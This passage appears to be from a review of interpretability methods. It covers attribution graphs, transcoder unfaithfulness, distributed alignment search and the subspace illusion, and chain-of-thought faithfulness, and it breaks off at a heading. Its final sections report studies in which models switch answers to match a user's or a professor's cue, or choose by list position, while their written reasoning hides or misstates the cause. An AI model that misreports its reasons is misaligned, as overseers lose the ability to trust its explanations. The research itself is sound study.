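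Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may also be wrong. For the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph merged these into features in layer 1, which removed a lot of repetition. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two then strengthened each other in later layers. The cross-layer graph omitted this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model has this interaction, the cross-layer graph is mechanistically unfaithful.

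### Frozen attention

Freezing the attention weights means a graph can show what information moved between tokens, but not why. On some prompts, the missing explanation is the most important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". The graph linked the answer to features that are active on tokens following "(b)". It didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

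The researchers investigated further and found three features that seemed to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The features probably draw the model's attention to the right option, but the researchers describe much of this account as conjecture. Someone who saw only the original graph might have concluded that the model picks B without considering the dates.

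*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the method to explain attention weights in terms of pairs of features and added these explanations to the graphs. A team at Fudan University has built replacement models with interpretable attention, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. A graph that leaves attention frozen still can't explain why the model attended to one option over another.

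Graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can be part of the explanation. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the researchers had to compare the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", where the "can't answer" features were active.

### Testing the graph on the original

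*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse used to study human disease. Researchers can learn a great deal from the mouse, but they have to check whether their findings hold in humans. Similarly, they have to check an attribution graph by changing a feature's contribution inside the original network and seeing whether the effects match the graph.

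Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the sum 36 + 59 in Haiku and tested it by suppressing features in the model. The graph had one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column while keeping the size about right. This result supports the separate pathways. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against taking such numerical coincidences too seriously.

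They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The effects on later features had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. A graph is therefore a good guide to which features will affect which others, though many individual predictions will be wrong.

Some agreement between a graph and an intervention experiment is almost guaranteed. If the graph has an arrow from feature A to feature B, changing A's contribution to the residual stream will change B's input by a fixed amount, because the experiment also freezes attention. If the graph continues from B to C and then to the output, it is more informative to check whether C and the output change as predicted. The case studies test this fairly loosely, because the researchers usually changed several features at once, often had to push them to negative values to affect the answer, and reported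 the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

A more demanding test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare all the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The effects differed even more in size than in direction, and the discrepancies compounded from layer to layer, so long paths in a graph need more checking than short ones.

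### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately by a method that the layer doesn't use. The layer simply takes the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns the same two features for each input. Olah then repeated one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the training data. With p making up only 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that recognised p and produced the whole answer to it:

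contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The network does not treat p specially, so the transcoder introduced this feature. It appears because of the penalty for active features. The layer's own method needs three active features to process p, one for each 1, while the memorised answer needs only one. Olah found that memorisation depends on p's frequency multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

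The difference appears as soon as the input changes slightly. If λ = 1, b = 2 and only the memorising feature is active near p, the feature's value at p is 3 − 2 = 1, and the transcoder correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1). The feature's value is now 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, so the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A graph of this transcoder would show the second output depending on the first input, although the layer's second output does not depend on it.

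A table of how much each output changes with each input, called the Jacobian, makes this visible. For the three inputs that are 1 in p:

| | Layer: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Transcoder: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a training penalty equal to the squared difference between the two tables, ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖². In this example the tables differ by 1 in six places, so the penalty is 6. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would take a huge amount of computation. Multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector v and taking the squared difference of the results takes much less, and gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

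In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, but some other features were still slightly off. The method may not work as well in language models. A transcoder could learn to manipulate its Jacobian with barely active features with large weights. If a network's concepts share neurons, its Jacobian will also contain interference that a good explanation should leave out, so a perfect match may be undesirable. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

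The toy model covers one layer, and Olah points out that replacing a network one layer at a time limits how far the replacement's method can diverge from the original's. Two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint because one feature can contribute to the outputs of many layers.

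### Two steps drawn as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a network with known steps. Its four inputs are each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

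i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer adds the results and subtracts 1, so i is 1 only if both pairs differ.

| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoder also kept the two steps, with second-layer features that took e, f, g and h as input. With a strong enough penalty, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. It had eight active features in the first layer. Four of them each responded to one of the four combinations that make the answer true, and the other four responded to pairs that did not differ. Together,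 the eight features produced the outputs of both layers directly from a, b, c and d.

A graph of this transcoder would have arrows from the inputs to i and none from e, f, g or h to i. Ablation shows that this graph is wrong about the original network. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1, and setting e to 0 in the original network changes i from 1 to 0. In the cross-layer account, i doesn't depend on e and should stay at 1.

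The training penalty encourages this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on each active feature depends on the length of all its output vectors joined together. One feature with an output vector of length 1 in each of two layers has a joint length of √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 2. An early feature that is already active can therefore take over a later layer's work while adding less to the penalty than a separate feature would.

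One objection is that a lookup table can easily replace a network with only 16 possible inputs, but not a language model. The researchers accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger networks. One critic suggested trying inputs between −1 and 1, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers found the test interesting but replied that two different methods can agree on every new input, just as people can multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school.

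Their reply holds even for this small network. A simplified version of the shortcut uses four first-layer features, one for each choice of signs:

i = Σ ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

This gives the same value of i as the two-step network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. Varying the input within that range therefore can't distinguish the two, but setting e to 0 can.

### Signs of the shortcut in language models

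The same study looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't simply reflect the model's activations. In Gemma, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it built up steadily with depth.

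The two kinds of graph can also lead to different conclusions. Gemma has memorised the MIT software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs and features for "sell" and related words. The cross-layer graph went almost directly from the words of the licence to the answer, as if the model were using a lookup table.

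Interventions somewhat favour the per-layer account. The general verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on verbs in a made-up licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features. But nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be right and the per-layer graph could show intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't take.

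They suggest applying a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, or letting features write only to the next few layers. Until someone shows that these changes work, comparing the two kinds of graph on the same prompt is a useful check. If the graphs differ on an intermediate step, ablating that step in the original network can help show which graph is right.

### Transcoder features and neurons

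Per-layer transcoders partly reproduce the neurons they were supposed to improve on. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders for "neuron features", whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. These features made up a minority of each dictionary but over half of all feature activity in late layers.

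They then used the idea behind Olah's remedy as a test. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP block's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone matched the MLP block just as well, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The interference that Olah describes may partly explain the low overall similarity, but it wouldn't explain why almost all the agreement comes from features that copy neurons.

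The other features were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starts. Only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron features. In smaller transcoders, most of the shared features were neuron features. A graph node that disappears when someone retrains the transcoder is unlikely to correspond to a part of the original network.

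A replacement model that kept only the most active neurons and added a trained linear correction preserved the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore make little difference to the original model's behaviour.

Transcoders did better than neurons at picking out very specific concepts. For about 76 percent of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on text containing the phrase, while the best neuron was for almost none of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features. They mostly studied per-layer transcoders. In a preliminary look at two cross-layer ones, features that relied more on writing to later layers resembled neurons less, which fits the shortcut theory but doesn't prove it.

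In attribution graphs from all but one of the transcoders tested, neuron features made up at least 40 percent of the nodes in the last third of the layers. This is partly reassuring, because those nodes correspond closely to parts of the original network. The other nodes need more evidence, such as a match in a second transcoder and an intervention with the predicted effect.

### Planning the next word

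Graphs can still be a valuable source of hypotheses if researchers test them properly. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used per-layer transcoders to study whether Qwen-3 models plan words before writing them. Earlier studies had often counted a model as planning if a probe could predict a future word from its activations, but a probe could do the same for a model that always writes the same word, which requires no plan.

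Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, requires an internal representation of a word that causes the model to write that word later. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to also cause the model to write a context that fits the word. For "The capital of Texas", a model might represent "Austin" before writing "is". This would be backward planning only if the representation caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

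A better test is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The largest model traced, with 14 billion parameters, correctly chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always wrote "a". In the largest model, graphs showed "accountant" features activating features for "an", which then raised the probability of "an".

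The researchers tested this path in several ways:

- They set the planning features to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly. This made "an" less likely where it was the right answer and hardly affected prompts that required "a".
- They multiplied the features by five on prompts that a model had answered wrongly. This made "an" much more likely where it was needed, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.
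- They changed the planning features while freezing all the others. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features, as in the graph.

The third test rules out the simpler explanation that the direction for "accountant" happens to overlap with the direction for "an" and directly raises the probability of "an". The model might still treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the number that follows. The model is much less likely to treat "is 1 dog" as a single unit. A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", was less successful.

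Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned across a whole line of verse. Given a line ending in "grab it", Haiku represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 for the same ability by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and adding features for a different rhyme. The largest model then used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with its normal rhyming success rate of about 60 percent, so it met the first condition.

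For the second condition, the researchers removed the last word of each line and had the steered model complete it. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often whether the rest of the line came from the steered run or the original one, so it had not written a line that led up to the new rhyme. In a few couplets, the larger models did have features for a specific upcoming word. Adding these features while the model continued a simple story sometimes produced a complete phrase that fit, such as "in the night", but the result depended heavily on the steering strength.

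## Algorithms matched to a network

Researchers can also start by writing a short program that does the task, then search the network for activations that behave like the program's variables. This format implies the strongest claim because a program specifies every step. A reader will conclude that the network runs this program and no other.

### Causal abstraction

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One program computes a + b and then adds c. Another computes b + c and then adds a. The two programs always give the same answer, so only interventions can show which one describes the network.

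Causal abstraction is the theory of when a program correctly describes a network in simplified form. It requires a map from the network's activations to the program's variables under which interventions on the two have matching effects. Changing an activation and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then changing the corresponding variable in the program.

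Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which are patches with a specific predicted result. They take a base input, here (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and a source input, (2, 5, 6), which sums to 13. In the left-first program, replacing the base's a + b with the source's gives 7 + 3 = 10. In the right-first program, replacing b + c gives 1 + 11 = 12.

Suppose the network's hidden layer has two activations, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and its output is h₁ + h₂. Copying h₁ from the source gives 10, as the left-first program predicts. Copying h₂ gives 9 and copying both gives 13, so no choice of activations gives the 12 that the right-first program predicts. Ordinary patching often checks only whether the answer moves towards the source's. This test is stricter because it requires a specific answer, 10, which is the answer to neither input.

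Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs (b, s) for which

N(b, with H set to its value on s) = A(b, with V set to its value on s)

Here N is the network, A is the program, V is one of the program's variables, and H is the activations matched to V. An accuracy of 1 means the network and the program agreed on every swap tested.

### Distributed alignment search

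A network may spread a variable over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions to swap:

1. The researcher writes a program and chooses one of its variables, a layer of the network, and a number of directions.
2. She draws many base and source pairs and uses the program to compute the right answer after each swap.
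3. For each pair, she replaces the base activation's component along the chosen directions with the source's, and runs the rest of the network.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the directions until the network's answers match the program's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. She measures IIA on new pairs.

For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] v

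A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many directions to use. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to the language model Alpaca.

The new pairs in step 5 are essential because a direction can match the wrong program on one pair and fail on another. In the network above, the activations are (3, 3) for the base and (7, 6) for the source. Swapping along v = (1, 2)/√5 changes the base activations to (5, 7), so the output is 12, the same as the wrong, right-first program gives. With (5, 2, 3) as the source, that program leaves the answer at 6, but swapping along the same direction gives 8.4.

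Testing on new pairs doesn't catch every mistake. For example, a network's hidden layer might just hold (a, b, c), with the output adding all three at once. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 always gives the left-first program's answer, and along (0, 1, 1)/√2 the right-first program's. Both programs have perfect accuracy, although the network never computes either partial sum.

In the original DAS experiments, the search found perfect alignments for two relations, equality and entailment between words. The entailment representation could be split into representations of the individual words, but the equality representation could not. Perfect accuracy for entailment therefore did not establish whether the network had already computed the relation at that point or was still storing the two words.

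### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a learned direction can pass the test by opening a path that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example copies its input x to its output y through three activations:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The activation h₁ is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The activation h₂ is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. In normal operation, all the information passes through h₃. The table shows the effect of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

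| What the experimenter patches | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The difference between the two runs is (4, 0, 4), and its component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (2, 2, 0). The difference comes entirely from h₁, but the patch writes half of it into h₂, which the output counts double. For any base x and source x′, the result is

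y = 2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

The direction therefore has perfect accuracy on every pair, although h₃ keeps its old value throughout.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for a direction that records which of the two names comes first. They searched once in the neurons of an MLP block that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task, and once in the residual stream after that block. In the table, a fall of 100 percent means that the correct name's average lead over the wrong one fell to zero.

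| What they patched | Fall in the right name's lead (%) | Answers switched to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the block's neurons | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

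Patching all the neurons slightly increased the lead, but patching one direction among them removed almost half of it. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The effect of the residual stream direction did not depend mainly on such a part, so DAS can also find directions that the model really uses.

Such directions are probably common. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones. They also showed that a ROME edit in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL is close to a patch of this kind, which helps explain why ROME can insert a fact at layers where causal tracing finds little.

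### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that the patches have these effects but reject the word "illusion". They argue that a good direction can fail the check for a disconnected part. The direction for h₃ alone is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector keeps only 20 percent of the effect.

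That figure depends on using the shortened vector as it is. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, restores the full effect. But the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same vector after rescaling and also passes, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this tiny network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP block has many output dimensions.

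Their deeper objection is that the three activations are only one way to describe the network. One can rotate the first two into

g₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, g₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

The output is then √2·g₁ + √2·g₂ + h₃, which equals x − x + x for an input x. In this description, the network copies x in two ways and cancels one of the copies. Patching g₁ changes the first term and leaves the other two unchanged, so the patch hasn't activated anything dormant.

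Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. But they argue that the equivalent rotation in a real transformer would mix an MLP block's neurons with the residual stream, two separate parts that seem to do different jobs. They also think it unlikely that every MLP block between two communicating heads contains strong signals that happen to cancel, especially since the directions appear even when the weights are random.

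The two sides also disagree about the GPT-2 evidence. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything because they often see much higher accuracies, such as about 85 percent in Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues answer that several parts usually contribute to a task, and that three with effects of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against another experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts, because one pair is easy to fit, as the (1, 2)/√5 direction shows.

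Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation can include a path that carries nothing in normal operation. It can if the aim is to control the output. If the aim is to show that the network runs a certain program, Makelov and colleagues have the better argument, because the patch sets h₂ to 2 and no input ever does that. If the experimenter holds h₂ at 0 during the patch, the output stays at 1, whereas patching h₃ still gives 5. Wu and colleagues claim less than the format suggests. They write that causal abstraction "cannot determine structural equivalence" and shows only that the tested interventions don't distinguish the program from the network.

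### Parts with more effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 results, even the residual stream direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small enough changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction.

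The toy network is linear, so the rule holds exactly. Patching the whole state from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output by 4. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises it by 4, along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and along h₃ raises it by 4. Some other directions raise it more, by up to about 8.3. A search that rewards larger changes would select the direction with the 8.3 increase, even though it pushes the output past its value at x = 5.

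DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the answer becomes more confident. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way at a point just before the output shifted the verdict on film reviews three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of seeking the largest possible effect, and this brought the learned directions' effects close to that target. Copying the whole state involves no learning, so it is a useful reference. If a learned direction has a larger effect, the excess is not evidence that the direction isolates the variable better.

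### Counting the explanations that pass

In very small networks, researchers can list every candidate explanation instead of searching for one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two binary inputs. They started from parts of the network and looked for what those parts compute, and they also started from candidate algorithms and looked for where the network might implement them.

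Starting from circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations on all inputs. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Starting from algorithms, they tested two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate gates. Both algorithms had matches with perfect IIA. A total of 159 remained after they discarded any match that a broader one already covered. In a second network, they tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four passed.

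Some of these explanations hardly differ. Let P mean "the inputs are not both 1" and Q mean "neither input is 1". Two of the interpretations of one circuit are

not (P implies Q)

not ((P or Q) implies (P implies Q))

The second only adds a step that never changes the answer, so the totals are higher than the number of rival accounts a person would care about. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so an alignment has to be right on only 16 ordered pairs. But the two algorithms in the first network are rival accounts, and so are matches that place the same gate in different neurons.

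The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce them further. This gives some hope that networks trained on more tasks have fewer competing interpretations. Nobody can list every interpretation of a language model, but repeated searches there also return different circuits.

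### Flexible alignment maps

DAS only rotates activations. The general definition of causal abstraction also allows curved, non-linear maps, as long as they are reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
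- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

In the proof, each activation belongs to only one input, so the map itself can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and put the result in a separate coordinate. After the experimenter swaps that coordinate, the reverse map turns the altered coordinates back into an activation. It can be defined to return an activation that makes the remaining layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited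 number of examples.

They therefore trained non-linear maps on real networks, including some that the theorem doesn't cover because they can't do the task. One task was to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) has the same truth value as (x₃ = x₄). With rotations, accuracy dropped in the third layer of a trained network, which suggested that the equalities were easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 percent even in a network with random weights.

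The other task was indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, and they matched the algorithm less well after training than they did with random weights.

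The flexible maps had low accuracy when the test prompts contained names that were absent from training, so they had learned something about particular names. They also failed to match an algorithm for the equality task that simply stores x₁, with accuracy staying at around 50 percent. Sutter and colleagues think the maps were too small to match it.

### What a restricted map assumes

Restricting the map to rotations helps because a rotation can't do much computing. Suppose an activation holds only two bits, A and B. No single direction separates the cases where the bits differ from those where they match. A flexible map can make that comparison itself, and the researcher would credit the network with a step the map performed. In the Pythia experiments, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

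Limiting the search to rotations assumes that the network stores each variable in a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane, separate from the subspaces of other variables. If the network stores a variable in a curved arrangement, the search may miss it, so low accuracy doesn't show that the variable is absent. Testing individual neurons makes the stronger assumption that each variable has its own neurons.

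It is unclear how often the assumption fails. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports non-linear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, but reports no known case of a pretrained language model using a variable that it stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence for non-linear storage and count the weekday circle as an example. The disagreement is partly about what counts as non-linear, since the circle lies in a plane and DAS can therefore swap it using two directions.

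High accuracy can mislead even when the map is restricted. The subspace illusion and the network that adds three numbers at once both involve only rotations, and Sutter and colleagues sometimes found rotations with higher accuracy than the network itself had on the task. Repeating the search on a network with random weights shows how high a score the search can reach when the network has learned nothing. Testing rival programs shows whether one of them scores higher than the others.

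DAS also checks only the final output. If a program has two variables in sequence, the experimenter can swap the activation matched to the earlier one and check whether the activation matched to the later one takes the value the program predicts. In the network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), for example, changing the result of a XOR b should change the activation matched to the final AND if and only if c XOR d is true.

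## Explanations written in sentences

A sentence about a network can leave out almost every step and still sound complete, unlike a program matched to the network, which has to specify them all. A reader told that a model "chose B because of the date" will conclude that there was one reason, that it came before the answer, and that a different date would have changed the answer. Researchers get such sentences from the reasoning that language models write before they answer, and from tools that translate activations into prose. Both produce fluent text whether or not it is true. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that infinitely many plausible stories could explain any behaviour after the fact.

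### Two claims about written reasoning

A model writes its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The answer can therefore depend on the reasoning, but it can also depend directly on the prompt. Someone who takes the reasoning as an explanation is claiming both that the text influenced the answer and that it mentions everything else that did.

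A written explanation can produce a model's answer without naming the factors that influenced it, and the reverse is also possible. A model might write a persuasive argument for B because the user seems to prefer B. The argument may then produce the answer, although it never mentions the user's preference. Another model might list every factor that mattered, but the list has no effect because the answer was settled before the model wrote the first word.

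### The hint experiment

The hint experiment tests whether the reasoning names one particular influence:

1. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. She adds a cue pointing to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. She keeps only the questions on which the model switches to C.
4. She checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

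*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues used such cues to shift models' answers in 2023, and that the models' reasoning did not mention them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, mention cues significantly more often than other models do.

Models' written reasoning still often omits the cue. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that the reasoning omitted the cue for at least 80 percent of switched answers. In two larger models, one of them a reasoning model, the rate was at least 65 percent on every dataset. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that families of reasoning models differ greatly in how often they acknowledge cues, and that models acknowledge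 cues that exert social pressure less often than cues that involve breaking a rule. Models also acknowledged some cues in their reasoning but not in their final answers, so rates depend on which text a study examines.

These rates also depend on the judge. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether each text mentioned the cue. Only 36 percent of the texts it picked out mentioned the cue, and it found only 31 percent of all the texts that did. So for every 100 texts it picked out, 36 were correct, and the full set contained about 116 that mentioned the cue. Because 100 is close to 116, the overall rate may be roughly right even though many of the individual judgments are wrong.

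A high rate of mentioning the cue isn't enough either, because a model could mention the cue every time, whether or not it affected the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore included cases where the cue agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway. They asked the model afterwards why it had given its answer, which is a slightly different test from reading its reasoning. The table shows how often the model attributed its answer to the cue.

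| Source of the explanation | User's opinion, when it changed the answer | User's opinion, when it didn't | Cue in an exam question, when it changed the answer | Cue in an exam question, when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained on tested explanations of its behaviour | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading Qwen's transcript | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

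Opus identified every case in which the user's opinion mattered, but only because it blamed the opinion in every case.

### Missing reasons and wrong reasons

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint experiment treats an incomplete explanation as a false one. Any short text leaves out most of what happened in the network, and omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false.

Karvonen and colleagues built a system that looks for odd behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompt and samples new responses to find the cause. Two of their cases show the difference between a false explanation and an incomplete one. In the first, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, citing the show's fame in its reasoning. When the show was moved from first to last place, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses instead of all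 30, about what random picks would give, so the main cause was the show's position rather than its fame. In the second, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson is a fascist dictator, and the model nearly always wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson. In 27 of 30 responses, the reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him, so it was incomplete but gave no false reason.

To find out how much of the problem is incompleteness, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the chance for Gemma 3 4B was close to 90 percent with 16 responses. They take the increase with k as evidence that the model's reasoning reflects the cue even when the model doesn't mention it.

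I find this unconvincing, because the measure has to rise whenever mentions occur at all. If each response mentions the cue with probability p, the chance of at least one mention is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.134 and k = 16, this is already 90 percent. For cues hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, the smaller models' curves stayed almost flat, but a very small p would also produce almost flat curves. A user normally reads one response, so p is the number that matters to her.

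### Changing the reasoning

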